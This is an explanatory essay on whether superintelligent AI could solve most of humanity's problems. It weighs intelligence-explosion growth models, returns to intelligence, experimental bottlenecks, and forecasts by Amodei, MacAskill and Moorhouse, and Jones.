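# Could superhuman intelligence solve most of civilisation's remaining problems?

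## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a population of such systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one. People disagree widely about how far it would solve humanity's remaining problems, such as disease, poverty, climate change, war and ignorance. Some expect it to solve most of them within a decade or two of its arrival. Others expect superb mathematics and faster drug discovery, but think conflict and shortages would persist.

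Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is which problems a superintelligence could solve if it existed, however long it had taken to build. The second is how fast intelligence can grow once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The third is what state humans and AI systems will be in after a period of very fast change.

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others. They may hold that a superintelligence could cure nearly every disease, but also that each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, so that nobody now alive will see the cures. AI could also improve quickly but achieve little elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, the skills used to find better algorithms, from the "broad" ones on which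 most economic value depends. On its account, narrow capabilities can accelerate without a matching acceleration outside the laboratory, which would leave hospitals and farms with little benefit. Someone confident about both speed and achievement may still fear the end state. A small group in command of the AI systems could abolish cancer and also make its own rule permanent. That would be lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as its rulers or values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

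### What would make a machine superintelligent

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good required superiority in every intellectual activity, which is slightly stricter than the definition above.

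Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is still used for a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by AI doing AI research, but authors differ on how extreme the escalation must be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses it for any rapid escalation that this feedback produces. Cunningham and colleagues use it only when capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. They also reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, since it may not if new ideas get harder to find or if the feedback loop has to wait for something other than intelligence.

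A machine could surpass people by reasoning better, by thinking faster or by existing in more copies, and these need not pay equally well.

Copies are the easiest to picture. Stewart (2026), in the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. But workers in the same field at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Growth economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power of at most one. If that power were one half, a hundred copies would make progress only ten times as fast as one.

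Speed helps with a different set of tasks. A mind that ran a hundred times as fast as a person's would get through a year of thinking in under four days. It could finish a long proof, where each step depends on the one before, nearly a hundred times sooner, but the extra speed would save little time for a biologist who spends most of the year waiting for mice to age.

Better reasoning is the hardest of the three to quantify, and perhaps the most important. A hall full of club chess players will usually lose to a grandmaster, however long they confer, because none of them sees the winning idea. Much of the recent modelling leaves out better reasoning. It starts with an AI that does research about as well as a human and estimates how quickly its efficiency improves, so that the same computer chips can do more work of the same quality. Ord calls the outcome a "labour explosion" and regards it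 as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Returns to intelligence

Returns to intelligence are how much more of a result a given increase in intelligence produces when other inputs stay the same. A complementary input is one that intelligence needs to produce the result, such as experiments, time, materials, data or consent.

A vegetable plot illustrates all of this. A beginner plants tomatoes too early, in the shade, and loses most of them to frost. An evening with a good gardening book might triple the next year's crop. Ten years of experience might add another third, and a doctorate in plant science a few per cent more. The returns to knowledge are large at first and then shrink, because the plot gets only so much sun and the fruit takes weeks to ripen. If a neighbour's tree also shades half the bed, knowing more about tomatoes won't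 remove it, because the neighbour has to agree to have it cut.

Economists would express the gardener's returns as an elasticity, the percentage change in a result caused by a one per cent change in one input. If ten per cent more skill brings two per cent more tomatoes, the elasticity is 0.2. Skill and intelligence have no agreed unit, so their elasticities are hard to measure, but the idea is useful even without numbers. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar concept, the "marginal returns to intelligence".

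The condition that other inputs stay the same matters because enough intelligence might change those inputs or reduce the need for them. A clever enough gardener might build a greenhouse, breed a variety that tolerates shade, or persuade the neighbour. Two people can therefore agree that intelligence has low returns when everything else is fixed but disagree about how much a superintelligence could achieve, because only one of them expects it to find a way round whatever is in short supply.

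### Three kinds of problem

Civilisation's remaining problems differ in what is missing.

Some problems remain unsolved because we lack knowledge. Nobody knows how to stop Alzheimer's disease or how to predict an earthquake a week ahead, and finding out would remove much of the difficulty. Intelligence has the most obvious role in problems of this kind, though learning about the physical world usually takes experiments as well as thought.

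In other cases the knowledge exists, but physical production or delivery falls short. Engineers have known for more than a century how to bring clean water and electricity to a town, yet hundreds of millions of people still live without one or the other. They lack pipes, cables, trained installers and roads, and the money to pay for them. More intelligence can make this infrastructure and labour cheaper, but people or machines still have to do the physical work.

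In the remaining kind of problem, people disagree or distrust one another. Two states can both have excellent maps and still claim the same territory. The essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* focuses mostly on problems of this kind. It predicts that AI will be much better at finding battery materials and identifying diseases than at getting patients to take their medicine or governments to act on the climate, and it points out that ending starvation requires no new technology. It concedes that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might make even these problems solvable, in ways that could be deeply unsafe. The essay's example of unhealthy habits fits this category less neatly, because a smoker and her doctor usually agree on the facts and even on the goal. The conflict is mostly between what the smoker wants today and what she wants for herself in twenty years.

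Most real problems mix the three. Solving climate change requires better ways to store electricity and make cement (knowledge), many power lines and factories (production), and a bargain among governments about who cuts emissions and who pays (disagreement). Solving one part often exposes the next. Chemists and doctors solved the scientific part of polio in the 1950s, and the vaccine is cheap to make, but the virus persisted for decades in places where fighting kept vaccinators away or parents suspected their motives. We therefore have to ask separately whether a superintelligence could solve each part of polio or climate change, and the part with the lowest returns to intelligence may determine how long the whole takes.

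### How growth can run

To discuss speed, let A stand for some measure of AI capability. A common model of AI that improves AI is a single equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

Here the constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly A's growth rate depends on its current level. When A doubles, its growth rate multiplies by 2 to the power p, but the next doubling also requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if p is greater than 1, and more time if p is less than 1.

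If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, because the distance to cover grows faster than the speed. The percentage growth rate falls, although A may keep rising forever. At p = 0, growth is linear, with the same amount added in each period. At p = ½, A grows in proportion to the square of time.

At p = 1 the two balance and every doubling takes equally long. This is exponential growth, like compound interest at a fixed rate. Economists call it a knife-edge because even the slightest change in p makes successive doublings either faster or slower.

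If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This growth is super-exponential, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising, and in this equation it is also singular, meaning A reaches infinity in finite time. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, p is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to the level already reached. If it is above 1 with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held constant, the acceleration is self-sustaining. They add that the elasticity can exceed 1 for a while and then drop as some input runs short, which would produce a spurt.

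Ord points out a possibility that the equation hides, in which the rate of change is proportional to A times the logarithm of A. Growth is then super-exponential but never singular, because A stays finite at every date. Finally, an S-shaped or logistic curve starts almost exponentially and then levels off, because a drag that was negligible at first grows faster than A. In the table, all five curves start at 2 and have the same first step.

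| Curve | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| S-shaped (ceiling at 10) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 | about 80,000 |
| Singular (p = 2) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | infinite | none |

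On the singular curve, A becomes infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 2 to 4 takes 2.5 periods, the next doubling takes 1.25, and the one after that 0.625, so the total never exceeds 5 periods. On the curve just above it in the table, the doublings take about 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 periods. These times also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum has no limit, so A remains finite at any given time.

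The early columns show why it is risky to predict the future from a few years of data. After three periods, the singular curve and its non-singular neighbour are both at 5.0, and the S-shaped curve is still close to the exponential.

People who use growth models with a singularity think the equation describes only part of the growth and stops fitting before the date of the singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes anything would actually become infinite. The period the model describes might be short and still cover an enormous range of capability, with a plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting level. Fast growth therefore does not determine how high the plateau is.

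Ord and some others write the exponent as r, but in this report r always means the return to research, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The shape of a curve also depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The same progress can therefore be linear on the index and exponential in task length.

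### AI in late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on that index, 174, on its release in November 2026; the previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The new record is above that trend, though it is a single data point. AI also does a growing share of AI research. According to a summary by Globaia, the independent evaluator METR judged in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because AI was helping its researchers. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions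 to the most important parts of model training on its own. In mathematics, AI may already be making highly significant contributions, if the newsletter *AI #196* is right that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. None of this yet amounts to superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight.

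## The view that greater intelligence removes most obstacles

On this view, a sufficiently capable mind could solve nearly every problem that is physically possible to solve. Shortages of time, materials and data seem unavoidable to us mainly because we are not intelligent enough to get by with less.

Several heads of AI companies hold some version of this view. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in a television interview the same year that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects discoveries that "aren't imaginable today", as Jackson (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*.

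*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes a post of 22 November 2026 in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave more of his reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for gifted school students. Those problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers or managers need at work, so Wang concluded that AI could not yet do their jobs because it lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical execution. Two years of work on those gaps produced AI that is very good at coding and cybersecurity. Wang now argues in the same way that if AI can help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a lack of intelligence no longer holds it back in any field. He describes the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta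 AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

Common Dreams pointed out that nobody had verified the proof when Wang wrote. Even if the proof holds, know-how, plumbing and experimentation are complementary inputs, and someone who thinks experiments are slow and expensive could accept Wang's list but expect far less from AI than he does. Wang also forecasts that AI will supply the missing inputs, which needs an argument. In *AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly listed the claim that superintelligence "can solve most of our problems" among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

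### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for the view starts from our nearest relatives.

1. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have largely the same parts.
2. This modest difference allowed humans to reach the Moon, while chimpanzees never got beyond simple tools.
3. Machines could exceed human minds by at least as much as human minds exceed those of chimpanzees.
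4. Therefore machines could do things as far beyond us as a Moon landing is beyond chimpanzees.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between human and ape intelligence comes from how the brains work, with size playing a smaller part. This is because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough, our ancestors would have evolved human intelligence much sooner. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an answer on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but denies that these must fall close to the human range.

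The obvious weak point is premise 2, which credits human achievements to human brains, whereas the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits them mostly to culture. A team of modern people trying to live off the land in Africa would probably do worse than a group of monkeys, according to the Inquirer's *Our collective brain*, because our success comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up and passed on. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes how cultural evolution has shifted thinking from individuals to whole communities and networks. Tests on young children, chimpanzees and monkeys, discussed in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*, also suggest that knowledge that accumulates over generations may be unique to people, and that collaboration may make it possible. If Henrich is right, the Moon landing is poor evidence of what one better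 brain could do, because it was the work of a very large number of people who had inherited thousands of years of writing.

In Yudkowsky's sharper version of the objection, a species can start to accumulate knowledge only once, and going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. If so, machines that share all their knowledge would not advance as much as humans did when they began to share theirs.

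He replies that chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, so individual intelligence matters as well as sharing. The printing press also brought enormous gains long after writing was invented, which is odd if all the benefit came from the first step. He adds that humans may have barely started to share what they know, since we rely on speech and years of schooling, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill into thousands of other AIs.

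I find the point about copying the most persuasive, because it works even if Henrich is right.

If human power comes from numbers and shared knowledge, AI systems begin with most of what people have written down and can run in enormous numbers. *Limits to Learning* draws a gloomier lesson from Henrich. It treats data as a fundamental limit on what we call intelligence, so an AI that had already read everything would have to collect new data at whatever pace the world allowed.

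Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of our ancestors' brains. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on electricity after buying better bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he argues that better "algorithms" in the brain must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Progress did not obviously slow down either. He puts about 3.2 million years between Australopithecus, an early upright ape, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us.

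The mathematics of natural selection also supports his view. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, evolution would have almost stopped.

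This is good evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to the human brain, but those returns were in offspring. Yudkowsky grants that competition for mates could have rewarded cleverness beyond its practical use. Henrich's account raises a larger difficulty. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he thinks genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, and that long childhoods and adaptable brains evolved so that people could absorb a growing stock of knowledge. If so, brains grew because there was more to learn, and the fossils would look much the same. The fossils also cannot show what happens above the human level. The comparison with chimpanzees makes another large jump plausible but does not show how large it would be.

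### From slightly smarter to far smarter

Premise 3 also assumes that somebody can build a machine far more intelligent than us. The usual argument for this is Good's, that smarter machines will design still smarter ones. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), identified the assumption behind this argument and named it the proportionality thesis. It is the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations would multiply intelligence by about 117.

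Chalmers thought this was the most promising place for an opponent to attack. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would never stop, but they would total only about 21 per cent.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers and others have not supported their growth assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Linear gains can still be large. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies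 a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Yudkowsky would add that human intelligence did not require exponentially larger brains, because the algorithms improved too. Neither transistor counts nor fossil evidence of brain size measures how much better a smarter AI is at designing its successor, so they do not settle the proportionality thesis.

Even if the thesis holds, an AI that is superb at designing other AIs might still have to wait years for the result of a clinical trial.

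### Ways round a bottleneck

Believers in the view reply that much of the waiting is avoidable.

1. The number of experiments that a discovery needs depends partly on how well someone can interpret them.
2. A better reasoner learns more from each experiment and thinks of faster ones.
3. When something other than thinking holds up the work, a capable agent turns its effort to that.
4. Therefore most bottlenecks that now look fixed would shrink for a superintelligence.

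*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, starts by conceding that faster thinking speeds up research less if experiments don't get faster too. It gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times as fast overall.

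A good enough thinker could also reduce the time spent on experiments. It might find the answer in existing data, replace one slow test with many quick and rough ones, or run several experiments together and separate their effects afterwards. It might order one bacterium that makes a hundred candidate drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. It could also skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Early GPS satellites could keep time with or without Einstein's correction, so the engineers did not have to settle whether it was needed before launch.

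Yudkowsky also notes that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are the bottleneck more often than equipment. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are exceptions, since physicists and astronomers use every available minute. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time.

The historical examples are less impressive than they first appear. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. These improvements clearly removed a bottleneck, but they came so late that they saved only 13 per cent of the planned time. Faster minds might have made them in the first year, though the project does not show whether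 they would have.

Proponents of this view also like to cite Einstein. His general theory of relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory on starlight during the 1919 eclipse. A careful reasoner could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. However, astronomers had needed decades of observations to measure the drift. Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly deduced Neptune's existence from the motion of Uranus, tried to explain the same drift by proposing a planet that does not exist. Brilliant people can get more from old data than their colleagues do, but they can also make mistakes that only new observations reveal.

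A more basic objection is that the data may not exist. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice. A model that learns more from each example still needs examples. Simulation has a related weakness, because AI researchers cannot judge success at a task they do not yet understand.

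A proof could show that a bottleneck has no way round it, but repeated failure could not, because all the failures so far are human ones. Some methods can be proved unworkable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes chaotic systems in which even the long-run statistics change unpredictably, so that no intelligence could reliably forecast them. A commenter on the forum version replied that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that do not depend on such forecasts. For example, a town that cannot predict its next flood can still build on higher ground. Proving a problem unsolvable would mean ruling out every plan, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and fundamental physics.

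Believers in the view face the same difficulty. If only a superintelligence could find a way round an obstacle, nobody can describe it now, and almost any problem might have a solution that we have not thought of. The claim that a way round exists becomes testable only when someone applies it to a particular delay and says how much shorter that delay should become. Even according to the website, experiments may limit how quickly AI can act, and Amodei thinks that several other factors will limit it too.

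### Room above the human level

The remaining argument concerns the human brain's own limits.

1. Human intelligence stopped where it did partly because neurons are slow and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.
2. Machines do not share these limits.
3. These limits have nothing to do with how difficult our remaining problems are.
4. Therefore useful intelligence probably extends beyond the human level.

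Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level of intelligence a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker". If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* estimates how much faster than a person a machine could think. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This is an estimate of what existing hardware could do in principle, not a forecast for any actual AI system.

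Brains would still face limits if they did not have to fit through the birth canal. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that physics constrains them too, partly because signals take longer to cross a larger body. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that trade-offs which constrain evolved brains need not constrain artificial minds. That seems right for many of these trade-offs, since a computer does not have to fit inside a skull or get its energy from food. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, so human ability is not the upper limit in at least one demanding activity.

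It is hard to deny that intelligence could exceed the human level, but this does not show that it could rise high enough to solve most of our remaining problems. In noughts and crosses, greater intelligence adds nothing because a bright child can already play perfectly. In chess, it kept adding strength well beyond the level of the best grandmaster. In a fair lottery, it does not help anyone pick the winning number. We do not know in advance whether curing Alzheimer's disease or preventing wars is more like chess or more like a lottery, and the possibility of greater intelligence does not settle the question.

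To argue that a superintelligence would be capable enough to remove most obstacles, believers usually appeal to technological maturity, a state in which nearly all technology that is physically possible and useful has been developed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a civilisation having economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He argues that if research never effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Superintelligence matters here mainly because it could bring about technological maturity much sooner than the very distant future. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a companion piece to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that it is hard to guess which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but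 easier to predict that they would run close to the limits of physics.

Bostrom's argument depends on research continuing for long enough, and it includes no timetable. Some capabilities might require experiments that take centuries, however clever the experimenters are. A technologically mature civilisation also might not use all the capabilities it has. Polio, for example, persists even though its vaccine is cheap.

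### What the view predicts

An AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would do little to confirm the view, because many of those who reject it also expect AI to be superb at mathematics. The useful evidence will come from fields where progress has to wait for things other than thinking.

| Where to look | What we should see if the view is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and other experimental fields | Each discovery needs fewer experiments and less time as AI improves | AI improves greatly, but each new drug takes as many trials and years as before |
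| Known bottlenecks, such as slow instruments | Delays shrink once AI systems work on them | The same delays persist for many years despite much better AI |
| Open-ended tasks | Practical results keep improving after AI passes the best humans | Results level off soon after that point in many different fields |
| Problems that remain unsolved | Most turn out to require something that physics forbids | Many persist although physics permits a solution |

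Slow regulators could keep drug development times long even if AI had made the science much easier, so the number of experiments and the success rate of drugs in trials are better tests than approval dates. The view on its own also includes no deadline, so a disappointing decade is easy to excuse. Wang's version is easier to test. In his account, AI became broadly useful in coding and cybersecurity about two years after it succeeded at contest mathematics. If the proof holds up and the same lag applies, experimental science should be moving visibly faster by the end of 2028.

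## The view that progress speeds up until other inputs run short

Other writers also expect AI to speed up progress enormously, but they think that as AI makes thinking abundant, a lack of experiments, equipment, money or human agreement will soon limit progress. Each further gain in intelligence would then achieve less than the one before. They disagree mainly about how soon this will happen and how far AI can relieve the shortages.

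### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known version is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It can work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and direct people. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working about ten to a hundred times as fast as a human. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. OpenAI's agents fall well short of it, since in October 2026 they still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours.

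Even a country of geniuses would have to wait for some things. Amodei lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and mice age no faster because someone is thinking about them quickly.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. A physicist with ten good theories and no measurements cannot tell which is right.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Small errors in today's weather readings grow until a forecast for next month is worthless.
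- Humans impose constraints, through laws, safety rules, habits and refusals.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

In his account, these limits restrict progress heavily at first and less later, because intelligence can be used to find ways around all of them except the physical laws. For example, a biologist who would otherwise have to wait for experiments on mice might develop a test that uses cells.

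Amodei estimates that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold acceleration is modest for millions of researchers who each think at least ten times as fast as a person, and it implies that most of the extra thinking would achieve very little.

Amodei's main reason for expecting as much as a tenfold speedup is that a few major discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. By his count, biologists make about one a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing. These tools help biologists work around complexity and scarce data, and he thinks many more talented researchers would find them much more often. This may be right, but it assumes that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery. If each tool depends on decades of earlier measurements, more talented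 researchers would help less. Amodei calls his predictions educated guesses.

Amodei is more worried about humans in his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. If they are not, some of the delays that hold up cures may also prevent disasters.

### A century of technology in a decade

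In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology as a whole, but they calculate it from the growth of research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows far faster. Each year, the computing power available to run AI models increases about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, which together allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold.

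While AI contributes only a small part of all research effort, growth in AI effort hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, total effort starts to grow nearly as fast as AI effort.

They estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation shows why. A workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year does about 1,240 times its first year's work over a century. To do as much in ten years, it would have to average 124 times its starting size and, because it would be growing throughout, end the decade several times larger than that. Their model also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out.

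MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a conservative scenario in which AI companies can no longer increase the computation used to train new models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the growth needed for a century of progress in that decade to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which leaves a thousandfold margin. They conclude that this much progress is more likely than not.

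The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. Multiplying the required thought by ten makes sense only if enough extra thought can make up for missing experiments. If thought alone can take a field only so far, even a thousandfold margin will not take it further.

They give several reasons to expect no such ceiling before a century's worth of progress has been made. They think AI could get round a bottleneck described in the previous section, for example by doing the equivalent of millions of years of human work on reanalysing old data and designing better experiments. They also expect that simulations will replace some experiments and that people will pay for more laboratories, and they point out that developers could train AI specifically for research.

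MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not limit it. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of advances. This may be true of technology as a whole, but people with cancer would still need progress in medicine. How much these advances would help with our remaining problems therefore depends on which fields speed up.

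### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

Faster technology would also leave people less time to make decisions. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They use this to argue against the plan of building an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend, and letting it solve everything else. They accept the plan for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it much better, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for superintelligence to help us deal with it.

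Other problems may arrive before superintelligence can solve them. A small group could use AI short of superintelligence to seize a country, and the group would then control the superintelligence that might have removed it from power. Engineered diseases or mass persuasion by AI could also do great harm before any AI is good enough to prevent it.

Sometimes the chance to solve a problem disappears before superintelligence arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate and leaders serve fixed terms, so the people in charge may still be those who held office when the acceleration began. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

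These examples weaken the idea that superintelligence could solve our problems in any order, because even excellent advice cannot help a government that has already collapsed or one that ignores it.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Whether tenfold progress is plausible in a given field depends on how much of the work AI can do and how badly the rest holds it up. The economist Benjamin Jones has turned this into a formal model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks and describes the effect of AI with three parameters:

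- the share of the tasks that AI performs;
- how productive AI is at those tasks;
- how strongly the tasks depend on one another, which is the strength of the bottlenecks.

The simplest case is a project whose stages follow one another and cannot replace one another. Let s be the share of the original time that goes on work AI can do, and let a be the number of times faster AI does it. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

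Suppose a project takes ten months, of which eight go on reading, calculation and design and two on an experiment. Here s is 0.8. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the eight months shrink to 0.8, the experiment still takes two, and the project takes 2.8 months. The speed-up is 10 divided by 2.8, or about 3.6. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes two months, so greater intelligence can't raise the speed-up above 5 unless the experiment gets shorter.

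The same arithmetic applies to the shopper in the previous section who swapped a horse for a car. In general, the ceiling is 1 / (1 − s).

### When more of one input can replace another

This ceiling holds only if AI cannot make up for the slow part of the project. It can often do so indirectly, by saving money. If thinking becomes almost free, a laboratory can spend nearly all of its budget on experiments.

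How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is 0, inputs must come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is below 1, a scarce input still limits total output. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Jones writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ, and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − θ). His value for a typical field, θ = −1, gives an elasticity of one half.

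In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among tasks so as to make the fastest progress. If s now stands for the share of the budget that goes on AI's tasks and σ for the elasticity, his result for a gain of a in AI's productivity is

speed-up = (1 − s + s/a^b)^(−1/b), where b = 1 − σ

When σ is 0, this reduces to the simple formula. The table keeps s at 0.8 and varies the elasticity. Jones's model covers only elasticities below 1, and the last two rows extend the same formula beyond that range.

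| Elasticity of substitution | AI 10 times as productive | AI 1,000 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 25 |
| 0.67 | 5.4 | 46 | 125 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 251 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 8.2 | 800 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of one half, the ceiling rises from 5 to 25 because experiments now get the whole budget instead of 20 per cent of it. This fivefold increase in funding multiplies the original fivefold gain by another five. The extra money helps only if it buys faster or more numerous experiments. It could pay for a hundred cages of mice at once, for example, but a study of ageing would still have to wait for the mice to grow old.

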